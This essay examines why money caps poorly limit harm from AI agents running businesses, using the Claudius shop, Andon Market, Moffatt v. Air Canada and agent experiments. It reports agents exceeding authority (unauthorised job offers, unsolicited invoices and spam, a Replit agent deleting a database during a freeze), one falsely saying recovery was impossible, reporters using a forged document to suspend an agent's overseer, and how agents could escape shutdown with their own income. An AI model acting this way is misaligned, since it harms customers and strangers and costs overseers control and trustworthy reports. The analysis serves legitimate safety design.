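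The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But Anthropic changed many things at once, and employees had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts, so the results don't show how well Claudius would have resisted a determined customer.

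Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to approve or refuse financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of free items fell by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the whole price of a sale with each one. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses, which made it a poor check on Claudius's decisions.

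An employee then proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January. Cash offered to lock in 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260 in total. The employee would buy the onions elsewhere, and the shop would pay the employee the difference if the price rose above $0.65, while the employee would pay the shop if it fell below. If onions rose to $1.30, the shop would owe $260, and at $3 it would owe $940. The shop's possible loss had no ceiling, and the contract cost nothing to sign, so even a spending limit of zero wouldn't have blocked it. Another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan.

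Claudius also offered an employee $10 an hour to guard the shop, which was below California's minimum wage and which it had no authority to do. These failures would have looked very different to a system that checked only payments:

| What the agent did or proposed | What a spending limit would record |
|---|---|
| Bought stock it would sell at a loss | The purchase price |
| Sold below cost, gave discounts or gave items away | Nothing |
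| Issued store credit | Nothing |
| Gave a cash refund | The refund, if the limit covers refunds |
| Sent customers to a nonexistent account | Nothing |
| Offered a price contract or a job | Nothing until the shop had to pay |

Reporters at the Wall Street Journal later tested the shop in their newsroom and, according to Il Sole 24 Ore, persuaded the agent to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5. They also used a forged board document to suspend Cash's authority, after which everything was free.

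### What a shop would have to cap

A limit on these losses has to be built into the checkout or accounting software, because the bank's records show only $60 coming in. The limit could cap any of several quantities, but none would cover every loss.

| Limit | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Price floor | No sale below cost without a person's approval | Refunds, credits and promises |
| Concession budget | $50 a week for discounts, free items, refunds and credits together | Bad purchases and contracts |
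| Stock limit | No more than $500 of goods on the shelves | Losses that build up as the agent restocks |
| Net worth floor | Stop trading once net worth is $200 below its starting level | Debts that nobody has recorded |

Cash's record is a good reason to put all concessions in one budget, because a cap on discounts alone would have looked successful while refunds tripled.

The net worth floor covers the most losses. In the cube example, it would stop the agent after five sales, when it had lost $200. But someone has to value the stock, and unsold cubes may not be worth what the agent paid for them, the same problem as with Lobstar Wilde's tokens. The software also has to deduct store credits and possible losses on contracts, which it can do only if the agent can't make an agreement without recording it.

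All of these limits would sometimes prevent good business decisions. A shop may sensibly sell sandwiches at a loss in the last hour of the day, but a strict price floor would force it to throw them away.

### A larger shop, with staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card to run it. By September, Luna had $60,000 left, and the store's revenue was far below the cost of running the model, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The $100,000 doesn't cap the founders' losses, because they also signed a three-year lease at a reported $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total.

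It isn't clear how much Luna decides alone. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's voice, lists orders and art consignment deals that Luna approved, and says it makes most daily decisions without human input. SFGate's reporter thought that people still had to rubber-stamp them. In a consignment deal, the shop pays the artist only after a sale, but it may owe money if it damages the work.

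*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, which also manages the shop's staff, dismissed an employee in August who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It did so after someone reminded it of an attendance policy that it had written and forgotten. Losing a job can cost a worker thousands of dollars in wages, and none of that would count toward Luna's budget. The staff do have some protection outside Luna's control, because Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026).

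### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise concerns a plane ticket. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the answer linked to a page stating that the airline didn't give the discount after a trip. Moffatt spent more than C$1,600 on flights between Vancouver and Toronto and then applied. Air Canada refused, though an employee admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading, and the airline offered him a C$200 coupon.

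Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". In February 2024 it ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

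The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was misleading, and it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the statement accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, a total of C$812.02.

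The airline had to pay Moffatt from its own accounts, even though the chatbot had no way of paying him anything. The liability arose from what the chatbot told him and what he did next. If the same answer had led 10,000 passengers to lose as much as Moffatt did, the damages alone would have come to about C$6.5 million.

A promise can also bind a company as a contract. If a company puts an agent in charge of sales or refunds, customers can usually assume the agent has permission to agree to ordinary terms. This doctrine, called apparent authority, might also leave a cardholder paying for an unwanted shirt. Once the customer accepts, the company owes the money, even if it had privately told the agent to offer less.

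To cap this kind of debt, a company has to restrict what the agent can promise. It could have the agent display only approved text about refunds and send any other request to an employee. If the agent needs to negotiate, the software could give it a budget for promises and deduct each promise when the agent makes it. That works only if the agent has to make promises through a form that the software can read, because an agent that writes freely to customers can make a promise in any sentence.

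### Rulings and laws since Moffatt

The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, and a Chinese court has since reached a different result on different facts. A chatbot had given a user wrong information about a university and offered to pay 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. In a ruling reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided that the offer didn't bind the chatbot's developer, because an AI system can't form legal intentions and the company hadn't made the offer itself. The user also hadn't shown an actual loss from the wrong answer, whereas Moffatt had bought tickets.

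The two cases differ partly in how believable the chatbot's promise was. Air Canada's chatbot was on the airline's website to answer questions about its fares, and its answer sounded like an ordinary airline policy. Very few people would expect a general chatbot to pay 100,000 yuan for a mistake. For the same reason, a customer who got a Californian car dealer's chatbot to agree to sell an SUV for $1 in 2023 would have had a weak claim to the car.

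New laws mostly make it harder for companies to blame the software. A law Utah passed in March 2024 bars companies from defending themselves against certain consumer protection claims by arguing that generative AI made the statement. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm had another cause or wasn't foreseeable.

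The UN's commission on trade law adopted a model law on automated contracts in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. It recognizes contracts made by automated systems without a person's review. Under an optional provision, a party can't rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected the action and the first party knew or should have known this. This provision would probably protect the car dealer but not Air Canada.

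### Fifty invoices to strangers

An agent can harm outsiders while spending even less. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents each got $300, a computer, an email address and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They also had Stripe accounts, which let them send invoices and take payments.

An agent running on Qwen 3.8 started a service that checked software projects for faults. When it reached its email provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to another provider and sent 113 more messages, until that one blocked it too. It then used Stripe, which emails invoices itself, to send 50 invoices, for $49 to $599 each, to people who hadn't ordered anything. An agent running on Grok 4.5 did the same on a smaller scale. It had also collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and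 advertised a résumé service to them, and one recipient complained of getting about three emails a day.

| Result for all seven agents | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money in their bank accounts at the start | $2,100 |
| Money spent from those accounts | About $360 |
| Cost of running the models | About $2,800 |
| Emails sent | 2,797 |
| Unsolicited invoices | $12,431 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 |

Bottleneck Labs stopped the two agents after complaints arrived and voided the invoices. The agents had spent an average of $51 of their $300, so halving the cap would probably have made little difference to the invoices. The bank balance would also have been misleading, because if a confused stranger had paid a $599 invoice, the agent's account would have shown a gain.

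The email limits came closer to measuring the harm, but each provider counted only its own messages, and neither counted Stripe's invoices. A better limit would have covered every message to a stranger, whichever service delivered it.

An agent with permission to use a database can delete or leak it without spending any money, and cancelling a payment card can't undo a leak. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, removing records on more than 1,200 executives. The customer, Jason Lemkin, recovered the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible.

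A cheap purchase can also be dangerous. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, reports that the agent running a café set up by Andon Labs ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. The eggs can't have cost much, and a burn to someone's face would have been far worse than the wasted money. A spending limit low enough to stop the order would also have stopped the café from buying ordinary ingredients.

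### What money still limits

A defender of money caps can fairly reply that doing harm on a large scale costs money. The Qwen agent had to buy a subscription to send more emails, and an agent with no money would have had to find another way. Advertising, computing and hired help also cost money. An agent with $50 can annoy hundreds of people, but it would struggle to run a fraud that needed an office and a staff.

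For this to work, the cap has to include the cost of running the model. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, that cost was almost 90 percent of the total and came out of a separate budget. The runs cost about $450 each on average, so a combined cap of $100 per agent would have ended them much sooner. The protection weakens as models get cheaper, because the same $100 buys more messages. It also doesn't prevent harms that don't need scale, such as one leaked file, or stop many agents from disrupting a market together while each stays within its own limit.

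### When an agent earns its own money

Income further weakens a prepaid balance as a cap, because each sale raises the most the agent can spend. An agent that starts with $300 and makes a profit of $100 a week can have $5,500 after a year without a top-up from the account holder.

The account holder invested only $300, so the balance still keeps them from losing more than that, as long as the agent can't take on debts. But it no longer limits how much the agent can do. A cumulative budget works better because if the agent may spend $300 in total, its sales don't raise that limit. The account holder can also have customers pay into an account that the agent can't use.

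An agent can escape both limits if it can receive and spend money where nobody enforces them. It might open a second account, ask customers to pay into a cryptocurrency wallet whose key it holds, or have a customer pay a supplier directly. Permission to open accounts therefore matters as much as the spending limit on its first account.

So far, agents have earned money more reliably in simulations than in real markets. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending machine business, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on November 30, 2026, three leading models each ran five real businesses for 77 hours, with $1,000 per business, and all 15 businesses lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742,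 not counting the cost of running the models.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, and sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per business, mostly because it spent heavily on advertising. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds, which a spending limit would not have done. Even so, Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it didn't yet have.

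Three days is a short time to build a business, so these results don't show that agents can't become profitable. Andon Labs found that by the end of 2025, the best models could run a real vending machine at a profit, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of why the company released its business software. Andon Labs worries that an AI system with its own aims could spend its earnings pursuing them. Anthropic also warns that more capable systems may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight.

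In all these tests, people paid for the models and could end the experiment by switching them off. An agent would be harder to stop if it rented computers with its own income, under an account its original owner couldn't close, because cutting off its allowance would no longer shut it down.
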